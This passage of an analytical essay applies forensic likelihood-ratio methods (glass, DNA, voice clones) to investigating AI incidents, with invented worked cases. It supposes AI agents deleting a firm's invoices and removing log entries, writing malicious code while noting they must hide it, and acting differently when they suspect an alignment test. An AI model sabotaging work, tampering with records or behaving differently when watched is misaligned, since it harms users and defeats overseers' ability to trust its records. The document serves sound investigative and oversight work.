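Suspecting an alignment test seems to have the opposite effect on conduct from suspecting a simulation. An agent that thinks its victims are simulated has an excuse to attack them, whereas one that thinks somebody is testing its alignment has a reason to hold back. Both beliefs can be correct in the same exercise, so it isn't enough for investigators to record that a model "knew it was a test".

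Anthropic has one piece of evidence that AISI couldn't obtain, because it required control over Mythos 5's training. In September, Anthropic reported that it had dropped some early alignment exercises from that training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and that this had been a mistake. It later took a copy of the model from midway through training and finished training it with a wider set of such exercises. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1.

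That supports Anthropic's explanation, but less than it appears to, because the scores also came from simulated scenarios. If the extra training also made the model quicker to spot an alignment test, AISI's explanation would predict a similar improvement, and the LR between the two explanations would be close to 1. Anthropic could strengthen the comparison by reporting how often each version suspected a test and repeating the comparison with scenarios that neither version could distinguish from real work.

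## Evaluating the questions in stages or together

The testers knew which model they had started in each run, so AISI and Anthropic could study what Mythos 5 was aiming at without first asking whether it was the culprit. Investigators won't always know which model was running. If the accounting firm's vendor used two companies' models and kept poor records, they might conclude there is a 90% chance that the developer's model wrote the deletion script. They then have to decide how to account for the other 10% when they ask whether that model acted deliberately.

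In staged evaluation, investigators settle the source question first and then treat the answer as fixed, or nearly so. In joint evaluation, they write complete accounts of the incident, each answering every question, and weigh all the findings against those accounts at once. Most people work in stages without thinking about it, and the errors build up. If investigators reach four conclusions in a row, each 90% probable provided the earlier ones are right, the probability that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

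Forensic scientists have argued about staging in three settings. In the first, they decide early whether two samples match; in the second, where a trace came from; and in the third, whether a recording is genuine. An argument that holds in one setting may fail in another.

### Declaring a match first

Suppose an examiner has a fragment of glass from a suspect's sweater and wants to know whether it came from a broken window. She measures how strongly the fragment and the window glass bend light. She can decide whether the two results are close enough to count as a match and, if so, report how often her method produces false matches. Or she can skip that decision and calculate a likelihood ratio from the measurements.

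In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended a procedure with a match stage. Morrison, Kaye and colleagues (2016), in *A comment on the PCAST report*, replied that examiners should skip the match stage. They cite earlier critics, including Ian Evett and the statistician Dennis Lindley.

Lindley had published a way of doing without the match stage in 1977. As *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* (2018) explains, his model separates two kinds of variation. Fragments of one window differ slightly from each other, and different windows differ by much more. If the examiner has measured the window often enough to know its average, the LR is

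LR = f(y; θ, σ²) / f(y; μ, σ² + τ²)

Here y is the fragment's measurement, θ is the window's average and μ is the average for all windows. The standard deviation is σ within a window and τ between windows, and f is the height of a bell curve with the given average and variance. Lindley's full version also allows for uncertainty about θ.

Say that σ is 1 unit, τ is 10 units, and this window happens to be an average one. A rule that accepts fragments within 2 units as matches will accept about 95% of the window's own fragments and 16% of fragments from other windows. (The numbers are invented.)

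| Fragment's distance from the window's average | LR using the match rule | LR using the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 6 | 10 |
| 1.9 units | 6 | 1.7 |
| 2.1 units | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 4 units | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The evidence hardly changes between 1.9 and 2.1 units, but the match rule switches from supporting the prosecution by 6 to 1 to supporting the defence by about 18 to 1. Morrison and colleagues call this a cliff edge. They also object that the rule gives the same value to a fragment that barely matches as to one that matches perfectly.

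The match rule can lose information about rarity too. If this window's glass were unusual, averaging 20 units from the general average, a perfect agreement would have an LR of about 73 instead of 10, because few other windows have such glass. PCAST wanted examiners to report their method's overall false positive rate, which is the same for common and rare glass. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* adds a legal objection to significance tests. These tests usually assume that the samples share a source unless the measurements differ enough, so the defence has to disprove the prosecution's case.

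Morrison and colleagues accept a match stage when the data are discrete and one source always gives the same result. A character-for-character search of a developer's log comes close to meeting these conditions, so investigators lose little information by recording only whether there was a hit. They can lose much more by recording only whether a detector found a watermark. If half the vocabulary is green, the KGW detector needs 40 green tokens in a 50-token text to report a watermark. Suppose the watermark raises the chance of a green token to 75%, and the tokens are independent. A text with 39 green tokens is then 1.5³⁹ × 0.5¹¹, or about 3,600, times more probable with the watermark than without it. The detector still reports no watermark, a result that had an LR of about 0.7 in Tamim and Khan's tests. Investigators who saw only that result would treat the text as weak evidence against the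 watermark, when it is strong evidence that the watermark is present.

### Linking source and activity

The argument against match thresholds concerns one question and one kind of measurement, so it doesn't follow that investigators should answer questions at different levels together. Gill and colleagues recommend calculating a separate likelihood ratio at each level and warn against using the ratio from one level to answer a question at a higher level. They blame this error for miscarriages of justice in the Jama and Adam Scott cases, where people treated a strong DNA match as equally strong evidence of what happened.

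They also discuss the trial of Amanda Knox, whom the Italian courts eventually acquitted. The prosecution said she had stabbed the victim with a knife from her boyfriend's kitchen. Her DNA was on the handle, but everyone agreed that she had cooked there. Stabbing someone and cutting food would leave much the same DNA on a handle, so this finding couldn't help show whether she had stabbed the victim, even if the DNA was certainly hers. The findings on the blade were more useful, because a scientist could ask how probable they were if the knife was the murder weapon. The blade had no bloodstains, and the starch grains on it were clean, although starch readily absorbs blood.

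Gill and colleagues allow an exception where nobody disputes the link between levels. If a small pool of blood contains a single DNA profile, an examiner can safely treat the source of the DNA as the source of the blood.

Someone still has to connect the separate calculations. Gill and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for this, and the University of Dundee's *Combining evidence* recommends graphical models, the broader family that includes Bayesian networks, for moving from source to activity. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a box for each uncertain matter and arrows showing what depends directly on what. Each box has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values in the boxes that feed into it. Software can then calculate how a finding in one box changes the probabilities in the others.

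Vink uses an invented case to show why the connection matters. Somebody has strangled a woman in her apartment, and police find a sweater in a bin outside. DNA from the neckband leads them to Mr X, who says he gave the sweater to a second-hand shop two weeks earlier. The defence also doubts that the killer wore it. Twenty fibres on the sweater match the victim's top.

The fibres are equally probable whoever the killer was, so an examiner who considered them alone would give them an LR of 1 for Mr X versus a stranger. But they help establish whether the killer wore the sweater, and if the killer didn't, the DNA on it has no bearing on who the killer was. Vink therefore gives the question of whether the killer wore the sweater its own box. The combined LR lies between 1 and the LR the DNA would have if it were certain that the killer wore the sweater.

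To put invented numbers on this, let w be the probability that the killer wore the sweater. If the killer did, there is a 90% chance of finding only Mr X's DNA if he was the killer and a 9% chance if a stranger was. If the killer didn't wear it, the chance is 80% either way. The LR is then

LR = [0.9w + 0.8(1 − w)] / [0.09w + 0.8(1 − w)]

When w is 50%, the LR is only 1.9. If the fibres are 60 times more probable if the killer wore the sweater than if not, finding them raises w to about 98% and the LR to 8.8, close to its maximum of 10. An examiner who reported the fibres and the DNA separately, each with its own LR for Mr X, would miss this increase.

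The starting value of w is a prior probability, which forensic scientists normally leave to the court. Vink thinks the expert can supply it if they explain how it affects the result. He doesn't accept 50% as automatically neutral, because the place where the police found the sweater is already relevant to the question. *A template Bayesian network for interdisciplinary casework* (Vink, 2025) generalises the model so that examiners can adapt it when the parties agree on one of the links.

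In an AI incident, a transcript can have the same role as the sweater. Suppose the vendor has a transcript from about the time of the deletion, but forty clients share the account, so it may have come from another client's agent. Its reasoning trace is evidence about what the firm's assistant believed only if it came from that assistant. If a folder name in the transcript also appeared in the firm's server log, the match would work like the fibres. It wouldn't itself be evidence about the assistant's beliefs, but it would make the reasoning trace stronger evidence about them.

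de Koeijer, Sjerps and colleagues (2020), in *Combining evidence in complex cases a practical approach to interdisciplinary casework*, offer a simpler way to organise this work. Experts pick out the parts of each side's story that science can help with and write activity-level propositions for each part. They then draw an "evidence scheme" that distinguishes serial from parallel evidence, which roughly means findings that form a chain and findings that bear on the same point side by side. As Vink describes their network, it combines one evaluation of whether somebody used an item in the crime with another of whether the suspect handled it at that time.

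### Real voices and cloned ones

Voice examiners have to decide both who is speaking and whether the recording is genuine. A threatening call that sounds like the suspect may come from somebody else with a similar voice or from a clone of the suspect's voice. In the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics' *Book of Abstracts* (2025), Kelly, Alexander and colleagues ask whether an examiner should check for deepfakes first and then compare speakers, or combine the two. They don't settle the question.

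Roegner, Werner and Braun (2026) later concluded, in *Can Spoofed Voices Compromise an ASR system?*, that examiners should verify a recording's authenticity before using speaker-recognition software. They tested such software on 60 clones they had made of one German speaker's voice, half with a commercial tool and half with an open-source one. When they compared one recording with another, the software rejected all the commercial clones and 90% of the open-source ones. When they gave it four genuine recordings of the speaker together, it rejected only half the commercial clones and none of the open-source ones.

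Gerlach, Sagasti and Alexander, in IAFPA's *Book of Abstracts* (2026), report a similar problem with voice clones from another open-source tool. For the speaker whose results they show, the software's scores for real and cloned speech largely overlapped. They want deepfake detection to become part of the standard analysis.

Both experiments are small, but they give good reason to check whether a recording is authentic. They don't show that an examiner has to settle that question before comparing speakers, and an examiner who relies on a yes-or-no check can end up discarding good recordings. Sagasti, Kelly and Alexander, in the same volume, ran 24 genuine recordings through an AI tool that removes echo. The processed recordings fell between the real and the fake ones on the features that detectors use, though the speaker and the words were real. The researchers suggest identifying what somebody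 did to a recording instead of sorting every recording into "real" or "fake".

Engineers who design systems to verify callers have worked out what a joint answer looks like. Wang, Kinnunen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Improving Scoring Fusion for Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification*, start from three possibilities: the real target speaker, another real person, and a spoof. One LR compares the target with another person, and a second compares the target with a spoof. It is tempting to multiply them, but they have different alternatives, so the product isn't the LR for the target against everything else. The correct combination, rewritten without logarithms, is

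LR = 1 / [(1 − ρ) / LR_person + ρ / LR_spoof]

where ρ is the share of spoofs among the cases where the real target isn't speaking. Suppose the recording is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect spoke than if another person did, but only twice as probable as if somebody cloned his voice. Multiplying would give 2,000. The correct LR depends heavily on ρ:

| Share of clones among the alternatives (ρ) | Combined LR |
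|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 167 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 100% | 2 |

A yes-or-no check for deepfakes would do badly here too. Suppose the recording is three times as probable if it is a clone as it is if the suspect spoke. An examiner using a strict check might discard it. But if clones make up only 1% of the alternatives, the combined LR is still about 32 in favour of the suspect having spoken.

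Wang and colleagues also show that a system that simply adds the logarithms of the two LRs can accept a caller who probably isn't the target. If there is a 30% chance that the caller is the target, a 65% chance that he is somebody else and a 5% chance that he is a spoof, the system accepts him because 0.30² is greater than 0.65 × 0.05. Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*, consistently got better results from nonlinear combinations than from linear ones on a public set of test recordings.

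They also point out that the formula for combining the LRs includes a prior probability, ρ, that can't be factored out. In ordinary speaker comparison, an expert can report the LR and leave the prior odds to somebody else. Here, an examiner who reports one combined figure has to assume how common cloning is. She can avoid this by reporting the two LRs separately, along with the combined result for several values of ρ.

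Investigators face the same choice when they use both an AI-text detector and a classifier that identifies which model wrote a script. If they run the detector first, it might miss a model's draft that a person had heavily edited, and they would stop without learning which model wrote it. The voice formula averages over the alternatives, as did the calculation that cut the classifier's LR for the deletion script from 50 to about 15.

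### When staging gives the right answer

Let M be "the developer's model produced the script" and D be "that model acted deliberately". Let E₁ stand for the source findings, such as a log match or a classifier score, and E₂ for the intent findings, such as replays. The probability that M and D are both true is

P(M and D | E₁, E₂) = P(M | E₁, E₂) × P(D | M, E₁, E₂)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any findings. At first sight it supports staging, since it has one factor for the source and another for intent given the source. But both sets of findings appear in both factors. An investigator working in stages usually calculates

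P(M | E₁) × P(D | M, E₂)

and one who treats the source as settled leaves out the first factor altogether. Staging is exact only if the investigator goes back and updates the source question with the intent findings, and also uses any source findings that bear on intent. The update is Bayes' rule again:

odds on M after E₁ and E₂ = odds on M after E₁ × P(E₂ | M, E₁) / P(E₂ | not M, E₁)

*Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* gives the same rule for adding any new finding to an earlier one. The posterior odds from the first finding become the prior odds for the second, as long as the investigator takes the first into account when assigning probabilities to the second. Otherwise, the investigator could count one log entry twice because it appears in two reports.

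The intent findings don't change the answer to the source question if they are equally probable whether or not the developer's model wrote the script. They also can't change an answer that is already certain, and they barely change one that is nearly certain. In the invoice case, the log match had an LR of 4,900, which would turn even odds into 4,900 to 1. An intent finding ten times more probable if another model wrote the script would reduce those odds to 490 to 1. If the investigators had only the classifier's LR of 15, the same finding would reduce the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

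Evidence about intent can also be evidence about which model was responsible. Suppose investigators replay the incident 100 times with the developer's model and it never writes anything that deletes the invoices. Investigators who had already attributed the script to that model would have to treat the original deletion as a rare event, while those who had left the question open would also consider that another model wrote it.

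Evidence about the source of an incident can also bear on intent. If the developer's log has no entry for the script, that is evidence against its model having written it. But an agent that deleted the invoices deliberately might also have found a way to remove the entry, so if the model did write the script, the missing entry is some evidence that it acted deliberately. An investigator who used the missing entry only to identify the source would overlook this evidence of intent.

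### Weights inside a broad proposition

The update has a complication. M covers both a deliberate deletion and an accidental one, and the intent findings have a different probability under each. Leaving E₁ out of the notation, their probability under M is an average:

P(E₂ | M) = P(E₂ | M, D) × P(D | M) + P(E₂ | M, not D) × P(not D | M)

The weights, P(D | M) and P(not D | M), are prior probabilities. So even a likelihood ratio for "this model produced it" depends on an estimate, made without the intent findings, of how likely the model is to have acted deliberately if it produced the incident.

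Suppose the script overwrote the invoices before deleting them, so they can't be recovered. Assume the chance of this is 60% if the developer's model acted deliberately, 2% if it made a mistake, and 10% if another model wrote the script.

| Prior probability that the developer's model acted deliberately, if it wrote the script | LR for the developer's model over the other model |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 |
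| 10% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 3.1 |

The same finding counts against the developer's model in the first two rows and in its favor in the last. Two investigators could agree on how probable the finding is under each specific account and still disagree about whether it incriminates the developer's model, because they weight the accounts differently. They would agree on how strongly the finding bears on whether the model acted deliberately if it wrote the script, because that LR is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30 whatever the weights.

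Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, give the general formula. If each side's proposition covers several accounts, then

LR = Σᵢ wᵢ P(E | Hpᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ P(E | Hdⱼ)

where Hpᵢ are the accounts on the prosecution's side, Hdⱼ are those on the defence's side, and the weights w and v each add up to 1. The weights on one side don't matter if all the accounts on that side make the findings equally probable. A classifier score for a script's style may come close to this, since a model probably names its variables in the same way whether it is deleting files by mistake or on purpose.

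The proposition "the developer's model wrote the script and acted deliberately" is false if that model wrote the script by mistake, or if another model wrote it, deliberately or not. Calculating a likelihood ratio for the proposition against its negation requires a weight for each of these three possibilities.

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, are more sceptical of LRs in general. Any expert's LR depends on personal choices, such as these weights, so they don't think a juror can simply adopt it as if it were a measurement. They want experts to show how much the LR changes under other reasonable assumptions, or to present the evidence another way if they can't.

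*Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* replies with an argument from the mathematician I. J. Good that the LR is the only logical measure of the value of evidence. The argument assumes that this value depends only on x, the probability of the findings under one proposition, and y, their probability under the other. Adding an irrelevant fact, such as the result of a coin toss, multiplies x and y by the same number and shouldn't change the value. Only functions of the LR, x / y, have this property. The argument is sound, but it doesn't settle whose probabilities x and y should be, which is Lund and Iyer's concern. Their advice to try several sets of weights seems right for AI incidents, because investigators have little past experience to guide the choice.

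### Separate examiners, joint combination

Joint evaluation gives the right answer if the probabilities are right, and staging approximates it. But staging lets a reader see which findings support which conclusion and challenge one step at a time. It also lets specialists work separately, which matters when the questions need different skills. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (2025), for example, concludes that detecting deepfakes takes different methods from comparing voices. In an AI incident, the person who can calibrate a classifier may know little about running replays.

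Separation also protects examiners from bias. Gill and colleagues distinguish the case information an examiner needs, such as the alleged activities and their timing, from information that could sway her, such as a witness having recognised the suspect. Someone comparing the deletion script with other scripts needs to know its programming language and what it was meant to do, but not that the transcript contains an apparent plan to destroy the invoices. Knowing about the plan might make her see more resemblance to the suspected model's style.

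Joint evaluation also takes more work. A complete table for ten yes-or-no matters requires 1,023 probabilities. A Bayesian network in which each matter depends directly on at most two others needs no more than 40, but in an AI incident many of those would be guesses. The result is harder to explain, especially to a court. In *Bayesian modelling of criminal cases as a whole*, Mackor asks whether judges can or should use such models.

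Most of the advantages on both sides are compatible if separate examiners study the findings and somebody else combines their results. Kuiper, De Koeijer and van der Peijl (2020), in *Interdisciplinary Forensic Investigations*, describe combining evidence from different disciplines for the courts, drawing on their work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. The systems that Kurnaz and colleagues build for checking voices are similar in this respect. They keep the speaker detector and the spoof detector separate, so that engineers can tell which one made an error, but tune them together and combine their scores before making one decision. For an AI incident, the procedure could go like this:

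1. The investigators agree on a short list of complete accounts, such as "the developer's model wrote the script, ran it, and took the invoices for duplicates".
2. Each examiner gets the list and the information her task requires, but not the other examiners' results. She estimates how probable her own findings are under every account on the list.
3. A different person combines the estimates, after checking whether any of the findings depend on each other.
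4. That person publishes the prior weights and recalculates the result with other reasonable ones.

Examiners should report how probable the evidence is under each account, not just one LR for their own question. The source examiner may think that the gap in the developer's log is more probable if the model acted deliberately than if it made a mistake. If she reports only an LR for M, she has to weight those two accounts herself, and nobody can later recover the separate probabilities.

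The person combining the results still has to judge how the findings depend on each other. If the log match and the reasoning trace both come from a record that the agent could have altered, one alteration could make both misleading, and multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would overstate the evidence. That person would need to include the agent altering the record among the possible explanations.

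Full separation won't always be practical. Calculating token probabilities requires the agent's input, which may include the messages that would bias an examiner, though a colleague or a program could run the calculation for her. In a small team, one person may have to do everything, but she can still write down her estimates of the source before she opens the transcript, and record any later changes and the reasons for them.

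When an investigation has too many records for people to read them all, AI models will probably examine some of them. Models are easier to shield from information than people are, because a fresh copy sees only what the investigators give it. Anthropic relied on this when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs from the PyPI incident. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so if one copy assesses the source and another assesses intent, whoever combines their findings shouldn't treat their errors as independent.

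## A worked case with numbers

A new account adds code to a public software project, and the code sends users' passwords to an outside server. Investigators search the machine of a contractor who runs security exercises with an AI agent. They recover records that appear to show that the agent's model, M, wrote and submitted the code. The contractor says he only ran exercises against simulated projects, and that several other people could use his machine.

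The case and its numbers are invented for illustration. Real numbers would be hard to find because digital examiners usually judge the strength of evidence informally. Schramp and Gruber (2026) review thirteen data-driven works that apply likelihood ratios to the traces devices leave, but these works deal with sensor measurements, movement patterns and streams of events, which are quite different from forged AI transcripts.

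The closest published calculation is probably Vink's for Mr X and the illegal files, which gives an LR of 1,428 for Mr X having knowingly downloaded them over a remote stranger having done so. The case of model M needs a third account, because M may have done it without knowing that the project was real:

| Account | What happened | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| D | M wrote and submitted the code, knowing that the project was real | 10% |
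| N | M wrote and submitted the code, taking the project for part of an exercise | 50% |
| F | Someone else wrote and submitted the code, and planted the records to blame M | 40% |

Nobody disputes that the records were on the machine or that they contain the code, so the priors already account for both facts. F includes the planting of the records but not what they say, so their wording is still evidence to weigh.

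The investigators have two findings. E₁ is that the code's style matches M's. E₂ is an entry in the records, apparently by M, stating that the project is real and that it must hide the change.

| Finding | Probability under D | Under N | Under F |
|---|---|---|---|
| E₁: style match | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| E₂: entry about a real target and hiding the change | 20% | 0.5% | 50% |

M's coding style shouldn't depend on what it believed about the project, so E₁ has the same probability under D and N. We give the entry a 20% probability if the model knew the target was real, because such a model might well not write this down. A model that thought it was in an exercise would hardly ever write it, but somebody trying to blame M would have a good reason to include a confession. We also assume that the style match and the entry are independent within each account.

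The investigators could check the 20% and the 0.5% by replaying M in similar situations, but not the 50%, which concerns how people forge evidence. Vink advises experts to say when the result depends on probabilities outside their field, and mentions criminologists as people who might help.

### One question at a time

Suppose the investigators treat the source question as settled once an answer passes 80%. M has a prior probability of 60%, the sum of D and N. After the style match it has

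P(M | E₁) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 = 85.7%

This passes, so they drop F and use the entry to choose between D and N:

P(D | M, E₂) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.005) = 0.02 / 0.0225 = 88.9%

They are now ready to report a probability of about 89% that M attacked the project knowingly. That figure is far too high, partly because it ignores the possibility that M didn't write the code. A more careful colleague accounts for this by multiplying the two results, but the product, 76.2%, is still far too high.

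### All three accounts together

To evaluate the accounts jointly, the investigators multiply each prior by the probabilities of both findings, then divide by the total, which is 0.058:

| Account | Prior × E₁ × E₂ | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 27.6% |
| N | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.002 | 3.4% |
| F | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.040 | 69.0% |

The account they had dropped is now the most probable one. The entry is 40 times more probable if M knew the project was real than if it didn't, and in the staged calculation they used the entry only for that comparison. They didn't estimate how probable the entry would be if someone had planted it.

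Averaged over D and N, the entry that appears to be a confession has a 3.75% probability if M wrote the code and a 50% probability if somebody planted the records. It therefore favours F by about 13 to 1. With these numbers, it is the best evidence that M wasn't involved, and it outweighs the style match, which favours M by 4 to 1.

The staged calculation gives the same answer as the joint one if the investigators go back and update the source question, as the general rule requires. The odds on M after the style match were 0.48 to 0.08, or 6 to 1. The entry changes them to

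6 × 0.0375 / 0.5 = 0.45

which is a probability of 31.0%. Multiplying by 88.9% gives 27.6%, as before. The colleague's mistake was to multiply by the old 85.7%.

Dropping F gives it a probability of zero, which no later finding can raise. A cutoff of 90% would have kept F, so the choice between two ordinary-looking cutoffs determines whether the investigators report 89% or 28%. *A template for constructing Bayesian networks in forensic biology cases* (Taylor, Biedermann and colleagues) ends its seven steps with a check for "absolute support", which should catch a discarded account like this one.

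### Which assumption carried the result?

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different inputs to see whether the conclusion survives. According to *A practical treatment of sensitivity analyses in activity level evaluations* (2024), it can test the data behind a probability, the uncertainty about the probability itself, or the assumptions built into the model. Here the investigators change one number at a time:

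| Change | D | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 3.4% | 69.0% |
| Entry has a probability of 80% under F, not 50% | 19.5% | 2.4% | 78.0% |
| Entry has a probability of 20% under F | 47.1% | 5.9% | 47.1% |
| Entry has a probability of 5% under F | 72.7% | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| Entry has a probability of 2% under N, not 0.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Style match has a probability of 80% under F, not 20% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 89.9% |
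| F has a prior of 10%, not 40% (D and N still 1 to 5) | 64.9% | 8.1% | 27.0% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the probability that a planter would write such an entry. D and F tie at 20%, and D is ahead below that. The investigators have no data on this probability, and reasonable people could disagree about it. A competent planter might avoid such a convenient confession, or might include it because they want people to notice it.

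The prior for F also matters, and a value of about 21% produces a tie. The style match matters because somebody who wanted to blame M might have imitated its style. If an imitator would match M's style as often as M does, the match doesn't help distinguish them, and D falls to 9%. Quadrupling the probability of the entry under N barely changes D, so refining that number would add little at this stage.

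If an investigator settles on 5% for the entry under F, the table gives an 18.2% chance that somebody planted it. The investigator may mistake the 5% for that chance. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, call the equivalent error in DNA testing the false positive fallacy, which is to think that if a laboratory wrongly reports a match for 1% of samples that don't match, any match it reports is 99% certain.

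The 50% is the chance of this particular entry if somebody has planted the records. The opposite error is to call that figure too high on the grounds that people very rarely plant AI transcripts. How often people plant them belongs in the prior for F.

Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, argue that a court should ask whether a reasonable change to the prior would change the decision, rather than look for the one correct prior. If the decision would change, that casts doubt on the case. The same test seems right for the other probabilities, and the case that M acted knowingly fails it. Vink's result changes less in the one variation reported. The LR is 1,477 if Mr X's computer had strong protection against intruders and 1,363 if it had weak protection.

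### Choosing the next record

The investigators could now look for a record that would settle the question without an argument about how forgers behave. Since D and F are the leading accounts, the best record is one whose contents would differ most between them.

The provider that runs M may have a log, signed when each entry was made, showing whether M produced this code for the contractor's account. Suppose there is a 95% chance of finding a matching entry if M wrote the code and a 1% chance if somebody else did. The investigators can work out in advance what either result would do, and compare the log with other options:

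| Next record | Chance of a result pointing to M: under D or N / under F | If the result points to M | If it points away from M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provider log | 95% / 1% | D 86.9%, N 10.9%, F 2.3% | D 2.0%, N 0.2%, F 97.8% |
| Second style comparison | 80% / 20% | D 57.1%, N 7.1%, F 35.7% | D 9.0%, N 1.1%, F 89.9% |
| Search of the machine for signs of forgery | 90% / 30% | D 51.1%, N 6.4%, F 42.6% | D 5.4%, N 0.7%, F 94.0% |

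The log is clearly the evidence to get, because either result would nearly settle whether M was involved. There is about a 70% chance that the investigators will find no entry, since F is the most probable account so far. The figures for a second style comparison overstate its value, because they assume it is independent of the first, and a good imitation could pass both.

A search for signs of forgery may do better than the table assumes. Hosch's *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?* describes an experiment in which students altered disk images to make it look as if someone had visited a website. Other students examined a mixture of altered and genuine images. They identified every forgery but wrongly called one genuine image forged, because its log files showed that time synchronisation was off. But there were only 13 students, and they knew to expect forgeries. Faking a website visit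 also means keeping many files on a disk consistent, so adding a sentence to a saved transcript is probably easier.

Replays of M can wait because, even if they ruled out N completely, the probability of D would rise only from 27.6% to 28.6%, assuming the replay results were equally probable under D and F. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. That is reasonable when nobody doubts which models took part. Here, interviews with the people who used the contractor's machine would be more useful than replays because they could change the prior for F.

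The provider's log also helps because it comes from someone other than the contractor. Sardianos and colleagues would require corroboration across organisations before anyone names a responsible party, since whoever controls the records may have altered them. They also point out that tamper-evident logs can show that nobody changed the entries, but not that the log is complete. Numbering the entries helps, because a deleted entry then leaves a gap.

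### What a missing entry would mean

If the provider finds nothing, someone will say that this doesn't rule M out. Biedermann and Vuille (2016), in *Digital evidence, 'absence' of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning*, criticise a Swiss court for similar reasoning. The court was deciding whether to keep detaining a man suspected of throwing a hand grenade at his estranged wife. Investigators had found no signal from his mobile devices at the scene, and the court said this didn't necessarily rule out his having been there.

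The remark was true, but the court didn't consider how well the missing signal fitted the man's claim that he was elsewhere. For model M, the missing entry would have a probability of 5% if M wrote the code and 99% if it didn't. The missing entry would therefore favour F by about 20 to 1, but wouldn't exclude M.

### After the log arrives

Suppose the provider finds the entry and the signature is valid. D rises to 86.9%, N rises to 10.9%, and F falls to 2.3%. The staged investigators had reported 88.9%, which is close to the new figure for D, but they were lucky. Their method would also have given 88.9% if the provider had found nothing, unless they reopened the source question.

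The 1% chance of an entry under F allows for errors that a valid signature on the log doesn't rule out. M may have repeated code the planter had pasted in, or the provider may have matched the wrong entry. Even rare errors of this kind can greatly lower the posterior odds. In a DNA example from Thompson and colleagues, the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. If the laboratory never reports a false match, the posterior odds are a million to one. If it reports one in every 10,000 comparisons of non-matching samples, the posterior odds fall to about 10 to 1.

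If the chance of a misleading entry were 10% instead of 1%, D would be 72.0% and F would be 19.0%. So the provider should explain how it matched the entry and say whether the code was already in M's input.

The log also changes which assumptions matter. The probability of the confession under F was crucial before, but raising it from 50% to 100% now lowers D only from 86.9% to 84.9%. The probability under N, which was unimportant before, is now critical. Raising it from 0.5% to 2% lowers D to 65.5%, and at 4% D and N are equally probable. It is now worth running replays, in which the investigators put M in exercises it believes are simulated and count how often it still writes that the target is real and that it must hide what it's doing. A model playing an attacker might write this more often than they assumed.

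If 200 replays produced no entries of this kind, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, D would be about 71%.

There is also an account missing from the list. M may have written the code thinking it was in an exercise, after which somebody added the confession to the records. The contractor might have a motive, if he had connected the exercise to the real project by mistake and wanted to blame M. Suppose this account has a prior of 5%, taken from N, and the same 50% chance of producing the entry as F. After the log, the results are:

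| Account | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| M knew the project was real | 41.9% |
| M didn't know, and the records are genuine | 4.7% |
| M didn't know, and somebody added the confession | 52.3% |
| Somebody else wrote the code and planted the records | 1.1% |

Adding an explanation with a prior of only 5% cuts the probability that M knew by more than half. The probability that M was involved hardly changes, staying at about 99%, because the provider's log supports it. But the log confirms only that M produced the code, and the confession still comes from a machine that several people could use.

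The investigators therefore next need a record that authenticates the confession. If the provider kept M's full output, they can look for the sentence there. Otherwise, they might be able to check the transcript against a hash that someone stored outside the system at the time, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes. This works only if the system hashed the transcript before anyone tampered with it.

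If the provider's copy contains the sentence, the investigators can rule out the possibility that the confession was added, and D returns to about 88%. If the provider's copy is complete and doesn't contain the sentence, they lose their main evidence that M knew.

Investigators who plan ahead would know whom to ask for these records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes agent developers responsible for building the logging system, and deployers responsible for configuring it and protecting it from tampering. Here the deployer is the contractor, whose records are the ones in doubt.

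### What the investigator could defend in a report

Before the provider's log arrived, the investigator could have supported only a weak conclusion. The two findings together were only 1.6 times more probable if M had acted knowingly than if somebody had planted the records. "The records are consistent with a deliberate attack by M" would have been true but nearly useless. Biedermann and Vuille illustrate the problem with an example from Aitken and colleagues, in which buying a lottery ticket is consistent with winning the lottery even though a win is very unlikely.

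With the log, she can defend the conclusion that M wrote the code, because it doesn't depend much on her priors. Even if she had given F a prior of 90%, the probability that M was involved would now be 76%, and few people who knew the circumstances would give F a prior that high.

She can also report that, assuming nobody altered the entry, the findings are 40 times more probable if M knew the project was real than if it didn't. The style match and the log don't affect that ratio, because both are equally probable whether or not M knew. The ratio depends only on one sentence and her estimates of how often M would write it in each situation.

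The 86.9% is harder to defend, since it also depends on the prior odds of 1 to 5 between D and N. If a reader thinks those odds should be 1 to 49, because M very rarely attacks targets it knows to be real, the probability of D falls to about 41%. Bozza and colleagues say that strong evidence can outweigh the prior, but a ratio of 40 is too small to do that here. Until she authenticates the confession, she should report M's involvement as well supported and leave open whether M knew that the project was real.

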